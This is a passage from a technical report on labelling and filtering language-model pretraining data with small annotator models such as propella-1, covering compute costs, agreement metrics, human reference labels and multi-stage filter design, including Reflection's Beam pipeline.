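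The 8-bit versions store numbers less precisely, which makes the 4B model about 20% faster with a negligible effect on its labels. The 0.6B model has less than a sixth of the 4B model's parameters, but at normal precision on an H100 it runs only 1.8 times as fast. A developer who has enough compute to run the smallest model can therefore often run a better one.

Labelling a million documents takes 10.3 H100-hours, so a billion take 10,300 hours. That is 14 months on one GPU, or a little over ten hours on 1,000. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the total cost is about $26,000. Fine-tuning the annotator accounts for a negligible part of the total.

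The speed test's result held in a large run on older A100 GPUs. At 27.0 GPU-hours per million documents, 500 million documents should take 13,500 GPU-hours. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million FineWeb2 documents on 3,936 A100s in approximately 3.5 hours, or 13,776 GPU-hours. The two figures differ by 2%, which is less than the rounding in the reported time. The GPUs do not have to wait for one another because each document is labelled independently.

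Document length matters more. Labelling the 122 million documents in the university archive took about 2,000 H100-hours, or 16 H100-hours per million documents. These documents averaged about 2,600 tokens, compared with roughly 1,050 in the speed test, so a developer with a corpus of books or PDFs should estimate compute from the number of tokens. For PDFs, labelling may be one of the less compute-intensive steps. Extracting the text from the archive's 15 million distinct PDFs took about 10,000 H100-hours, five times as many as labelling the whole collection.

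Labelling a corpus on the scale of a recent training run takes substantial compute. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 18.71 billion documents for Marin, an open project that trains language models. At the 8-bit rate, propella-1's 4B model would take about 193,000 H100-hours to label them all. Removing duplicates first would save about 24,000 of those hours, because Marin's deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents.

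Whether that is expensive depends on the model that the corpus will train. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a 4-billion-parameter annotator reads 25 trillion tokens, and the developers then train a model with *P* billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Ignoring the prompt and the written labels, the ratio of labelling to training is

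(2 × 4 × 25) / (6 × *P* × 15) ≈ 2.2 / *P*.

Labelling would add 28% to the computation needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters, but less than 1% for a model with 400 billion. Developers of small models therefore have much more reason to use an annotator that needs less computation, label only documents that pass simpler filters, or reuse existing labels.

### Reusing published labels

Idahl and colleagues published their labels as propella-annotations so that others would not have to repeat the work. The first release contained 3.0 billion records, all from the 4B model. Of these, 1.63 billion covered FineWeb2 pages in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. Another 695 million covered German and Finnish pages from HPLT 3.0, a second web collection, and 365 million covered PDFs. For English web pages, the release covered only the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC,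 which has 156 million documents.

The dataset has since almost doubled. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, lists it at 5.89 billion rows. Producing that many rows at the 8-bit H100 rate would take about 61,000 GPU-hours.

Each record includes an identifier, so a developer can match the labels to the text and filter it without running an annotator. The records are small enough to search on modest hardware. But the labels apply only to the annotated versions of the documents and follow propella-1's rubric. Any systematic mistake by the 4B model also affects every corpus that developers filter with its labels.

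## Testing whether the labels are reliable

A record can have a permitted value in every field and still describe the page wrongly. Developers find out how often this happens by comparing the annotator's labels with reference labels on documents it did not train on. The result depends heavily on how they measure agreement and who supplied the reference labels.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, the share of documents on which the two labels match, is a poor measure for rare labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents are unsafe, and an annotator flags 14 of them along with 10 safe ones:

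| | Unsafe in the reference | Safe in the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator flags it | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Annotator does not flag it | 6 | 970 | 976 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The labels match on 984 documents, so accuracy is 98.4%. An annotator that called every document safe would reach 98.0%. Recall is 14/20, or 70%, and precision is 14/24, or 58%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 64%.

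Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance. The annotator calls 2.4% of the documents unsafe and the reference calls 2.0% unsafe. If they did so independently, their labels would still match on 0.024 × 0.020 + 0.976 × 0.980 = 95.7% of documents. Kappa is the share of the remaining 4.3% that the annotator achieves:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.984 − 0.957) / (1 − 0.957) ≈ 0.63.

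Perfect agreement gives 1, and the annotator that calls everything safe gets 0.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) extends this to ordered scales. On a scale with *k* values, a disagreement between values *i* and *j* has the weight

*w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)²,

so an error of two steps counts four times as much as an error of one. The score is

QWK = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ.

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of documents that the annotator labels *i* and the reference labels *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the annotator's overall rate for *i* multiplied by the reference's overall rate for *j*. For a yes/no label, QWK equals Cohen's kappa.

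A high QWK can hide a complete failure on one value. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents, 960 are safe, 20 raise mild concerns, 10 are NSFW, eight are harmful and two are illegal. An annotator labels them all correctly except the eight harmful ones, which it labels NSFW. Its QWK is 0.97. This mistake doesn't affect a developer who removes everything labelled NSFW or worse, but one who keeps NSFW text and removes harmful text would miss every harmful document. If the annotator had labelled those eight documents safe, its QWK would be 0.71.

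For properties that can take several values at once, developers can use intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of values that both the annotator and the reference chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the reference labels a page analytical and procedural, and the annotator labels it analytical and instructional, the IoU is 1/3. A property's score is its average IoU over all documents. IoU doesn't correct for chance agreement, so if 70% of documents have no technical content, an annotator that always answers "no technical content" scores 0.70.

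Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label is much more common than the others. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) therefore also reports an adjusted version, which for a yes/no label equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The annotator in the first example would score 0.97 on this version, and an annotator that never flags anything would score 0.96, so it is no better than accuracy for measuring how well an annotator finds rare harms.

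### propella-1's evaluation

Idahl and colleagues tested propella-1 on 3,000 documents. The reference labels came from Gemini-3-Pro, a large Google model, with its reasoning effort set to high. The team used QWK for the 11 ordered properties, F1 for personal data and IoU for the five properties with several values, and left out the one-sentence description. The overall score is

(11/17) × average QWK + (1/17) × F1 + (5/17) × average IoU.

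The 4B model scored 0.779, the 1.7B model 0.737 and the 0.6B model 0.729. The 4B model agreed with Gemini-3-Pro more than the smaller Gemini-3-Flash and several much larger open models did, even though those models all had the full rubric in their prompts. The 1.7B model's lead of 0.008 over the 0.6B model is too small to matter much. Storing the 1.7B model's numbers in 8 bits removed most of that lead, lowering its score by 0.006.

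The formula gives all 17 properties equal weight, so content safety and personal data each make up 1/17 of the score, or about 6%. If the 4B model's safety labels were no better than chance, its overall score would fall from 0.779 to about 0.733, assuming its safety score is now close to its average. That is still above the 0.6B model's score. The overall score is therefore almost no guide to how well a model would work as a safety filter. A developer should look at the separate scores, which Idahl and colleagues chart for every property. Even the safety score is a QWK, so it does not show what share of harmful pages the annotator finds.

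The test also provides limited evidence about rare labels and small languages because it has only 3,000 documents. If toxic text about hate and violence were as common in them as in Common Crawl, about six documents would contain it. An even split among 57 languages would give each language about 53 documents. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their samples for individual languages may be too small to reveal differences in reliability.

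### Agreement with another model

The documentation for propella-1 treats Gemini's labels as correct, assuming they are as good as labels can get. But in their paper, Idahl and colleagues warn that Gemini's reference labels may contain the same mistakes as propella-1's training labels, because frontier models produced both. They also cite evidence that language models favour text resembling their own output.

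When the teacher model and the reference model make the same mistakes, the annotator's agreement with the reference rises even though its labels are no more accurate. Suppose the two models are each wrong about a yes/no question on 10% of documents, and the annotator copies the teacher perfectly. If the models make their mistakes independently, the annotator agrees with the reference on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of documents. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it agrees on 100%. In both cases the annotator is right 90% of the time. For example, if both models label news reports that quote slurs as hate speech, the annotator will learn to do the same, and the test will count every such label as correct.

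Testing against a model that applies the same rubric also can't show when the rubric gives a bad result. In an example from Idahl and colleagues' documentation, the 4B model labels the greeting "Hi, its me Max." as containing personal data. This follows the rubric, which counts a private person's name as personal data. But a first name alone doesn't identify anyone, and a person checking the label would probably object to a filter that removed the text.

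Agreement with a strong model is still useful evidence, because such models often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 earlier studies in which people had labelled texts for concepts such as negative campaigning. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also corrected for chance and works with any number of raters. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. Agreement was lower in the other seven studies, both among people (0.28 on average) and between people and the same models (0.29 to 0.44).

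Agreement with human labels depends, however, on whether the humans are experts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a test of 11 models on 20 tasks, in which the models' labels were closer to non-experts' labels than to experts'. No model was consistently the best. An annotator trained on such labels may therefore miss dangerous medical advice that a doctor would recognise.

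### Human labels in 35 languages

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had people grade pages to produce their reference labels. Their system, JQL, grades educational value in 35 European languages. They took 511 English pages that Llama had already graded for FineWeb-Edu: 100 for each grade from 0 to 4, and the only 11 available with grade 5. Fifteen people graded the pages using FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three people for each page. The reference label was the majority grade, or the average if there was no clear majority.

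In a pilot, some raters partly misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric, so the team held a training session before the main study. In the main study, a majority of raters gave the same grade to 78.5% of the pages, and the highest and lowest grades differed by at most two points for 86%. Ali and colleagues consider this a high level of agreement. But a two-point difference is large for a filter with a threshold of 3, because one rater can give a page a 2 and another a 4, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

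The team machine-translated the pages into all 35 languages and used them to compare 12 language models as possible teachers. They ranked the models by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the pages, regardless of the grades they give. The best three from different developers were Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-3.1-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse than the rest.

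Gemma had the highest Spearman correlation but one of the lowest F1 scores, because it tended to grade pages one point higher than people did. Suppose people grade five pages 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model grades them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, but none of the grades match, and the QWK is 0.80. A filter that keeps pages graded 3 or higher would keep three pages using the model's grades but only two using people's.

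Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should choose annotators by how well they rank pages, and then keep a fixed percentage of pages from the top of the ranking instead of setting a threshold at a particular grade. This makes sense for educational value, where a developer wants the best text available, but it doesn't suit safety. A developer removing harmful pages doesn't know in advance what percentage to remove, so the labels have to be right.

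The team trained small heads on frozen embeddings to predict the three teachers' grades. Averaged over the 35 languages, the heads' grades had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with the human grades, slightly higher than the teachers' own. This is partly because the heads produce decimals, which separate pages that a teacher would give the same whole number. A test against the teachers' grades could not have shown this improvement, because it counts every departure from a teacher as an error, even when the head is right.

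The heads also worked in languages that had no training labels. On translations of the test pages into Arabic, Thai and Chinese, the correlations were similar to those for European languages. Results were clearly worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model was trained on little text in them. A developer who adds a language should therefore check whether the embedding model represents it well, since the heads depend on that representation.

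Every page in these tests began as an English web page. The tests show that JQL can grade translated pages, but pages first written in other languages, such as those of a Thai forum or a Maltese newspaper, may differ from anything in the sample. Most of the raters were computer scientists from the team's own laboratories, and some had co-written the paper, so another group might apply the rubric differently.

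JQL's labels were useful for training. Across 13 languages, models with 2 billion parameters scored 7.2% higher when trained on data selected by JQL's stricter filter than on data selected by FineWeb2's hand-written rules, even though JQL's filter kept 15.8% fewer tokens.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

A developer can also test an annotator without reference labels, by changing something about a page that should not affect its label and checking whether the label stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran this kind of test when they rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's annotator rose by 0.30 points, the smallest rise among the three annotators they tested. The averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by 0.43 and 0.41.

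They then tested FineWeb-Edu's annotator on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. The rewritten pages scored higher on average than the originals in all 26, so the effect extends beyond the academic subjects that the annotator already favours. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median for the original pages.

In the same study, master's students, three to a page, graded 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. The researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, and also sampled evenly across the model's grades. The even sampling made high grades far more common in the sample than on the web. When a model gives a page a very high grade, its mistakes are more likely to be too generous than too strict, because the scale leaves little room for a higher grade.

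JQL's results also suggest that the typical gap is smaller. Ali and colleagues used the same rubric on pages not selected for sensitivity to style, and found that the grades of Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, were well aligned with those of their raters. The two studies used different raters, pages and models, so comparing them does not show what caused the difference, but a developer should not subtract 0.77 from every grade.

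### Checking propella-1 with a second classifier

Style is a concern for propella-1 too. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote, starting mainly from Wikipedia articles. The developers of SYNTH used propella-1 to compare it with other open corpora, and SYNTH came out well ahead on educational value and reasoning. To check that propella-1 was not simply rewarding an encyclopedic style, they scored six English corpora with FineWeb-Edu's annotator:

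| Corpus | Average grade (0 to 5) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 2.23 | 2.10 to 2.35 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.72 | 1.56 to 1.88 |
| FineWiki (Wikipedia) | 1.64 | 1.49 to 1.79 |
| Common Corpus | 1.49 | 1.36 to 1.62 |
| FinePDFs | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.49 |
| FineWeb | 1.21 | 1.09 to 1.33 |

SYNTH again scored highest, by a margin too large to be due to sampling error. Wikipedia scored much lower, so an encyclopedic style cannot fully explain SYNTH's score.

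The check is still weak support for propella-1's labels. The second classifier grades a page higher after a model rewrites it in the style of Wikipedia, so it is a poor choice for ruling out that bias. It was also trained on a large model's grades, so it may share mistakes with propella-1. The people who ran the check had made the winning dataset, and they used only 100 documents from each corpus. They tested only educational value, not safety, personal data or the other properties.

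Comparing averages also reveals little about individual documents. Two annotators could rank the six corpora identically and still differ on which pages in each corpus to keep. The averages don't always match either. FineWeb-Edu's annotator gave PDFs and web pages similar scores, with overlapping confidence intervals, but in German text propella-1 gave its highest label for educational value to 7.4% of PDFs and only 0.6% of web pages. The difference in language may explain some of this. Document length may also contribute, because the SYNTH team scored only the first 2,048 tokens of each document.

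### A test procedure

A developer who plans to filter a corpus needs to test the model's labels against human labels on documents from that corpus. The test should measure the decision the filter will make. If the filter will remove pages labelled harmful or illegal, the most important figures are recall and precision for those two labels treated as one class. QWK is also useful for comparing annotators, but it cannot replace recall and precision.

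A random sample would contain too few harmful documents, so the developer should enrich it, for example by running the annotator first and then sampling separately from the documents it flags and those it does not. Suppose it flags 24,000 of a million documents. People read 400 of these and find that 232, or 58%, are harmful, which implies about 13,920 harmful documents among the 24,000. They also read 1,000 of the 976,000 unflagged documents and find six harmful ones, which implies that the annotator missed about 5,860. Estimated recall is therefore 13,920 / (13,920 + 5,860), or 70%.

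This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just six pages. A 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed pages runs from about 0.3% to 1.3%, so recall could be anywhere from 52% to 84%. Reading more flagged pages would hardly help. The developer should instead search the unflagged pages with a different method, such as a word list or another model, and take extra samples from the pages it finds. The developer should also keep sampling the remaining pages, since both methods may miss the same ones.

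Whatever the method, each sampled document has to count in proportion to the number of documents it represents. Otherwise, enrichment inflates kappa as well as precision. If the annotator from the first example had the same recall and false alarm rate on a sample in which 20% of the documents were unsafe, its kappa would rise from 0.63 to 0.76.

The human labels need testing too. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveyed research papers that used people to evaluate long texts written by models, and found that only 22% described any procedure for ensuring label quality. JQL's pilot showed that raters need training on the rubric as well as a copy of it. At least three people should label each document independently, without seeing the annotator's label, and the developer should report how often the raters agree. The test documents should differ from those used to refine the rubric, or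 the results will be too favourable.

Human raters agree more about some properties than others. For *PII-Bench* (2025), raters who marked personal data agreed 95.1% of the time, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.91. For *SWARM* (2026), trained raters judged whether web documents supported Russian propaganda narratives, and their alpha was only 0.54. The person who settled their disagreements decided in 62% of cases that the document did not support the narrative. The raters' typical mistake was to treat a text that only mentioned a claim as supporting it, which is also a typical mistake of harm filters. Labels for harmful content therefore probably need more raters and clearer instructions than labels for personal data.

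The level of human agreement also helps interpret the annotator's score. A kappa of 0.55 is about as good as another person could get if trained raters have a kappa of 0.55 with one another, but it is poor if they have 0.91.

The developer should then calculate the scores separately for each property, language and type of text. Suppose a test has 150 harmful pages in English and 50 in Thai, and the annotator finds 120 of the English pages and 10 of the Thai ones. Overall recall is 65%, but it is 80% in English and 20% in Thai. Scores can also differ by type of text, because a safety label is most likely to raise false alarms on news reports, medical pages and fiction. Separate scores for text about vulnerable groups would show whether the filter removes too much of it.

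*Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of how programmers use language models, reports its comparison of human and model scores in a way that developers of annotators could copy. Alongside QWK, it gives the average size of the errors, whether the model scores too high or too low, and the agreement within each category, and it examines individual disagreements. The direction of the errors is especially useful because a developer can correct a constant shift like Gemma's by moving the threshold, but moving it cannot correct errors that go both ways.

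A full test of this kind takes a lot of work. With 200 harmful pages, a measured recall of 70% has a confidence interval of 63% to 76%. Rating that many pages in each of propella-1's 57 languages, with three raters per page, would take 34,200 judgements, or 1,140 hours at two minutes each. That total doesn't include reading safe pages or testing other properties. A developer can reduce the work by starting with the languages that supply the most tokens and the labels that cause documents to be removed.

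## Combining labels into a filter with several stages

To turn labels into a filter, a developer has to decide which values to reject. With one label, that means choosing a threshold. With several, the developer also has to decide which checks to run first, whether a good value on one label can make up for a poor value on another, and how many good documents they will accept losing to the annotator's mistakes.

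### The order of the stages

Developers usually start with the checks that need the least computation. Language identification, length rules and lists of web addresses are fast enough to run on a whole crawl. The small language model then labels the documents that remain. A much larger model, or a person, checks only the documents with doubtful labels, such as those that a classifier gives a 40% probability of being harmful.

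The first stage largely determines how much compute the second needs. The 4B propella-1 model takes about 10,300 H100-hours to label a billion documents, but 4,120 if simple rules have already removed 60% of them.

The best order depends on how much each check removes as well as what it costs. Suppose one check costs *c*₁ per document and passes a share *p*₁, and another costs *c*₂ and passes *p*₂. Running the first check first costs *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ per document, and the reverse order costs *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁. The first check should therefore go first if

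*c*₁ / (1 − *p*₁) < *c*₂ / (1 − *p*₂).

A rule that uses one unit of compute per document and removes 10% of documents has a ratio of 10. An annotator that uses 1,000 units and removes 70% has a ratio of about 1,430, so the rule goes first even though it removes far fewer documents. Checking propella-1's labels in a different order doesn't change the compute used, because the model writes all 18 in one record.

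The order of the checks can change which documents are kept only when a check depends on other documents as well as the one being checked. For example, if a developer keeps the top tenth of pages by educational value, removing spam beforehand changes which pages are in the top tenth. Similarly, if deduplication keeps a damaged copy of a page and deletes the intact one, a later check on content integrity will remove the damaged copy, and the text is lost.

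The company Reflection reduced this risk when it prepared the data for Beam, its first language model with publicly available weights. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the deduplication step removes whichever copy ranks lower on source and quality. A hash of the full text first finds exact copies, then MinHash finds likely near-copies, and finally a slower comparison counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate each likely pair. The team also discarded PDFs with many thousands of pages, which were usually of very low quality, before using GPU time to read text from page images. Safety filters can work in stages too. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a keyword list selected documents for a classifier to check.

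### Hard exclusions and adjustable thresholds

A hard exclusion removes a document for one label, such as illegal content, whatever its other labels are. If a developer combined all the labels into one score, a document with instructions for making a weapon could pass the filter because it was well written and closely reasoned. Personal data also needs a fixed rule, but that rule can be to mask the data and keep the page. Developers also exclude text that would spoil their tests. Reflection removed any training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item.

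The best quality threshold depends on how much text the developer needs. A developer who is short of Finnish text can reasonably accept pages with plainer writing or more advertising, but the shortage doesn't justify accepting leaked medical records.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Missing one illegal document can be serious, so a developer should set the threshold for illegal content for high recall and accept more false alarms. Missing one mediocre blog post does little damage, so a quality threshold can give more weight to keeping good pages.

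Storing the labels with the documents, instead of deleting every page that fails a quality check, lets a developer change a quality threshold without running the annotator again. Reflection attached quality signals and classifier scores to its web pages before filtering them, so that the team could select pages in different ways later. The hard exclusions should be a separate step, so that loosening a quality threshold can't bring an excluded document back.

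### Requiring all conditions or any

A filter with several conditions can keep only the documents that pass all of them, or every document that passes at least one. Suppose 40% of pages have at least basic educational value and 30% have at least explanatory reasoning. If the two labels are independent, requiring both keeps 12% of pages and requiring either keeps 58%. In practice, pages with educational value probably tend to contain explanatory reasoning too. If 25% of pages have both, requiring both keeps more pages than under independence (25%) and requiring either keeps fewer (45%).

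It makes sense to reject a page that fails any check for faults, because good writing doesn't make up for scrambled characters. Pages can be useful in different ways, so it makes more sense to require only one merit than all of them. For example, a garage's report on a stalling van has analytical reasoning but minimal educational value, so a filter that required both would discard it.

As an example of what separate labels allow, Idahl and colleagues suggest selecting documents that have deep reasoning, little commercial bias and no personal data. The van report fails this filter because it gives the owner's phone number. A developer who masks personal data can leave out that condition, and can combine "all" and "any" in one filter:

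```
keep the document if
    content_safety is "safe" or "mild_concerns"
    and content_integrity is "complete" or "mostly_complete"
    and commercial_bias is "moderate" or lower
    and ( educational_value is "basic" or higher
          or reasoning_indicators is "explanatory" or higher )
```

The van report passes, whether its commercial bias is labelled minimal or moderate.

A filter that accepts pages with any one of several merits also lets in more poor pages. If two merit labels each wrongly pass 5% of poor pages, a filter that accepts either merit passes up to 10% of them.

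Developers can also require a document to meet more than one condition before they remove it. For web pages about code, Reflection used rules that removed a page only if it had a suspicious feature and a classifier also gave it a low quality score. A page with unusual formatting could stay in the dataset if its content was good.

### How much four conditions keep

Suppose a filter has four conditions, and a developer has measured how many documents pass each one in the whole corpus. If the labels are independent, a million documents shrink as follows:

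| Condition | Pass rate | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or mild concerns | 96% | 960,000 |
| No personal data | 85% | 816,000 |
| At least basic educational value | 40% | 326,400 |
| No more than minimal commercial bias | 80% | 261,120 |

If the four labels are independent, the filter keeps 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.80, or about 26% of pages. Real labels are rarely independent, and the same four pass rates can give very different results. If every page with educational value also passes the other three conditions, the filter keeps 40%. If no page fails more than one condition, the failures add up to 4 + 15 + 60 + 20 = 99%, and the filter keeps 1%.

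Even a moderate correlation between labels noticeably changes how many pages the filter keeps. If 95% of educational pages pass the commercial bias condition, compared with 80% of all pages, the filter keeps 31% of pages instead of the 26% predicted by multiplying the pass rates. Because multiplication gives only a rough forecast, a developer should run the complete filter on a labelled sample.

The number of documents a stage removes is also a poor measure of how much its condition matters. In this example, the safety condition removes 40,000 documents if it comes first and about 10,900 if it comes last, although the final corpus is the same.

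So far, the example assumes that every label is correct. Suppose instead that each of the four conditions wrongly rejects 5% of the pages the developer wants to keep. If the mistakes are independent, 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of those pages pass all four conditions, so the filter loses about 19% of them. Ten such conditions would lose about 40%. Adding a condition without checking that it removes enough bad pages can therefore make the corpus worse.

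When all the labels come from one model, their mistakes probably overlap. An annotator that misreads a page in an unfamiliar dialect may give it poor labels for quality, density and reasoning together. If each label wrongly rejects the same 5% of good pages, the filter loses only 5% in total, but that may include nearly all the good pages in that dialect.

### The arithmetic of rare labels

False alarms are a particular problem for safety labels because unsafe documents are rare. Suppose 0.5% of 100 million documents are unsafe, and the annotator has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of safe documents. It flags 450,000 of the 500,000 unsafe documents, but also 995,000 of the 99.5 million safe ones, so more than two thirds of the documents the filter removes are safe.

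Whether this is a good result depends on what the developer cares about. The filter reduces the share of unsafe documents from 0.5% to 0.05% and removes only 1% of the safe text. But the false alarms are unevenly spread across the corpus. Mendu and colleagues found that most of their annotator's false alarms were news reports about hate, so a filter like this one could remove much of the corpus's reporting on some subjects.

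A second check can rescue many of these pages. Suppose a larger model rereads only the flagged documents, confirms 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the safe ones. The developer can also lower the annotator's threshold so that it finds 98% of unsafe documents but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and leave more of the decision to the larger model:

| Filter | Documents the larger model reads | Unsafe documents removed | Safe documents removed | Unsafe documents left |
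|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 0 | 450,000 | 995,000 | 50,000 |
| Annotator, then larger model | 1,445,000 | 427,500 | 99,500 | 72,500 |
| Lower threshold, then larger model | 5,465,000 | 465,500 | 497,500 | 34,500 |

Adding the larger model without changing the threshold prevents 90% of the wrongful removals, but it leaves more unsafe documents in the corpus, because the larger model rereads only flagged documents and can't find the ones the annotator missed. With the lower threshold, the filter removes more unsafe documents and fewer safe ones than the annotator does alone, and the larger model still reads only 5.5% of the corpus.

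Real gains would probably be smaller. The safe documents that reach the larger model are the ones that look most like unsafe documents, so that model will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary pages. If it is also the teacher model, it may make the same mistakes as the annotator and confirm its wrong labels.

When a label is rare, reducing the false alarm rate can raise precision greatly. Software that reads text from page images sometimes gets stuck and repeats the same words, and Reflection built a detector for these pages. It finds 92% of them, wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages, and has a precision of 89.5%. These figures imply that about 0.55% of pages have the fault, close to the rate of unsafe documents in the example. The annotator in the example has similar recall, but its precision is only 31% because its false alarm rate is 1%. A safety label is unlikely to match that detector,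 though, because harm is much harder to recognise than repeated words.

### Different thresholds for different text

Idahl and colleagues used propella-1 to compare properties, sources and languages. All three comparisons are reasons to avoid a single threshold.

An audit of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers found that documents in the higher tiers had, on average, better writing and denser information. The tiers are therefore useful, but the top tier also contained incomplete documents and heavily commercial ones. Raising the threshold on Nemotron-CC's quality score to remove these would also remove complete and impartial documents with slightly lower scores. A developer can instead take the top tier and add separate conditions for integrity and commercial bias.

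The next comparison covers four collections of German text: 496 million web pages from FineWeb2, 645 million from HPLT 3.0, and 36 million documents each from FinePDFs and German Commons, a collection of openly licensed text. propella-1 gave its highest label for educational value to 7.4% of the PDFs and 0.6% of the FineWeb2 pages. A filter that required this label would therefore keep about 2.7 million PDFs and 3.0 million FineWeb2 pages, even though FineWeb2 has nearly 14 times as many documents. Analytical reasoning was also about 12 times as common in the PDFs as in the FineWeb2 pages.

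A developer who kept the top tenth of each collection would get a very different mix of 3.6 million PDFs and nearly 50 million web pages. Most of those web pages would have less educational value than many of the PDFs that the filter rejected. Ali and colleagues' advice to keep a fixed percentage of pages therefore works best within one source, or across sources that the developer has ranked together.

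Sources also differ in their faults. HPLT 3.0 had more fragments and damaged documents than FineWeb2, so the same content integrity condition would remove a larger share of HPLT 3.0.

Idahl and colleagues compared the labels of FineWeb2 pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. All the pages had gone through the same processing, but their labels differed between languages, most for commercial bias and information density and less for educational value and reasoning. The team concludes that each language needs its own thresholds, because a uniform one may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

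This conclusion depends on why the labels differ. Idahl and colleagues think the cause is probably that each language's web contains a different mix of pages. If Swedish pages really are more commercial than Finnish ones, for example, a uniform threshold treats equally commercial pages the same, and loosening it for Swedish means accepting more advertising in return for more text. That may be worthwhile, but it doesn't correct an error. If propella-1 instead labels ordinary Swedish product pages as more commercial than comparable Finnish ones, the threshold does need correcting. The comparison has no human labels, so it can't distinguish these explanations. A developer could find out by having people label a sample of pages in each language.

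Different languages can also need different rules in the earlier stages. Idahl and colleagues note that a rule requiring punctuation at the end of a sentence fails in languages that don't use it, and that limits on word length make no sense in languages written without spaces.

### Beam's separate filters for technical text

Reflection's pipeline for Beam uses different filters for different subjects. The team started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion after removing exact copies. Many developers would next apply rules like those of MassiveWeb, an earlier DeepMind dataset, which check features such as document length, word length and the proportion of symbols. Reflection found that these rules removed a lot of good technical text, probably because formulas and code don't look like ordinary prose.

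The team therefore sorted the pages by subject first. Three small classifiers scored each page for mathematics, code, and science and engineering, in that order, and the page went into the first group whose threshold it passed. The remaining pages were split by language into English and non-English. Each group then had its own deduplication and its own rules. The table shows how many trillion tokens were left after each step, leaving out non-English pages, which had a separate pipeline:

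| Group | Sorted by subject | Near-copies removed | Rules applied | Classifier applied | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | not used | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 7% |
| Total | 111.01 | 52.67 | 19.50 | 9.74 | 9% |

The rules removed 68% of the remaining tokens from general English pages but only 15% from science and engineering. For comparison, the team applied the standard MassiveWeb rules to the technical web text in its final corpus. Those rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each technical group, or about 1.8 trillion in total, which is 13% of all the unique tokens in Beam's pretraining data.

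This comparison covers only text that Reflection had already kept. It shows that the two approaches disagree strongly, but finding out which text produces a better model would require training a model on each version. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding of that kind from the developers of Nemotron-CC, who saw standard rules remove 18% of high-quality tokens and got better models when they exempted high-quality documents from the rules. Running the simplest rules first saves computation but can delete pages that a later stage would have rated highly.

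Reflection chose the rules for each group by measuring how well they separated good text from bad. A large model graded a random sample of several thousand documents per group from 0 to 4. For a rule that removes a share *r* of the tokens, the team defined efficiency as

*e* = (average grade of the kept tokens − average grade of all tokens) / *r*.

The average over all tokens is (1 − *r*) times the kept average plus *r* times the removed average. Substituting this into the formula gives

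*e* = average grade of the kept tokens − average grade of the removed tokens.

A rule that removes tokens at random has an expected efficiency of zero. If a rule removes 20% of the tokens, and the kept text averages 1.7 while the removed text averages 0.7, its efficiency is 1.0.

A program tried many rules with one or two conditions and ranked them by efficiency. The team read examples of what the top-ranked rules would remove and keep, chose one rule, sometimes adjusted its threshold, and applied it. They then repeated the search on the remaining documents until no rule removed enough bad text to justify the loss. Reading the examples is a safeguard, because any mistake in the large model's grades carries over into the efficiency score.

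For general English pages, the last stage ranked the text with a quality classifier, divided it into 20 buckets with equal numbers of tokens, and kept the top nine. The best threshold depended on the size of the training run as well as on the text. In tests with different numbers of buckets, the smallest models did best with the top three and the largest with the top six. Beam was to train on far more text than any of the test models, so the team kept more.

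Reflection also removed NSFW text and masked or removed sensitive personal data throughout the pretraining corpus. It describes this filtering in a single paragraph and gives no removal or error rates. Outsiders can see how much text the quality filters removed, but not how much harmless text the safety filter removed or how much harmful text it missed.

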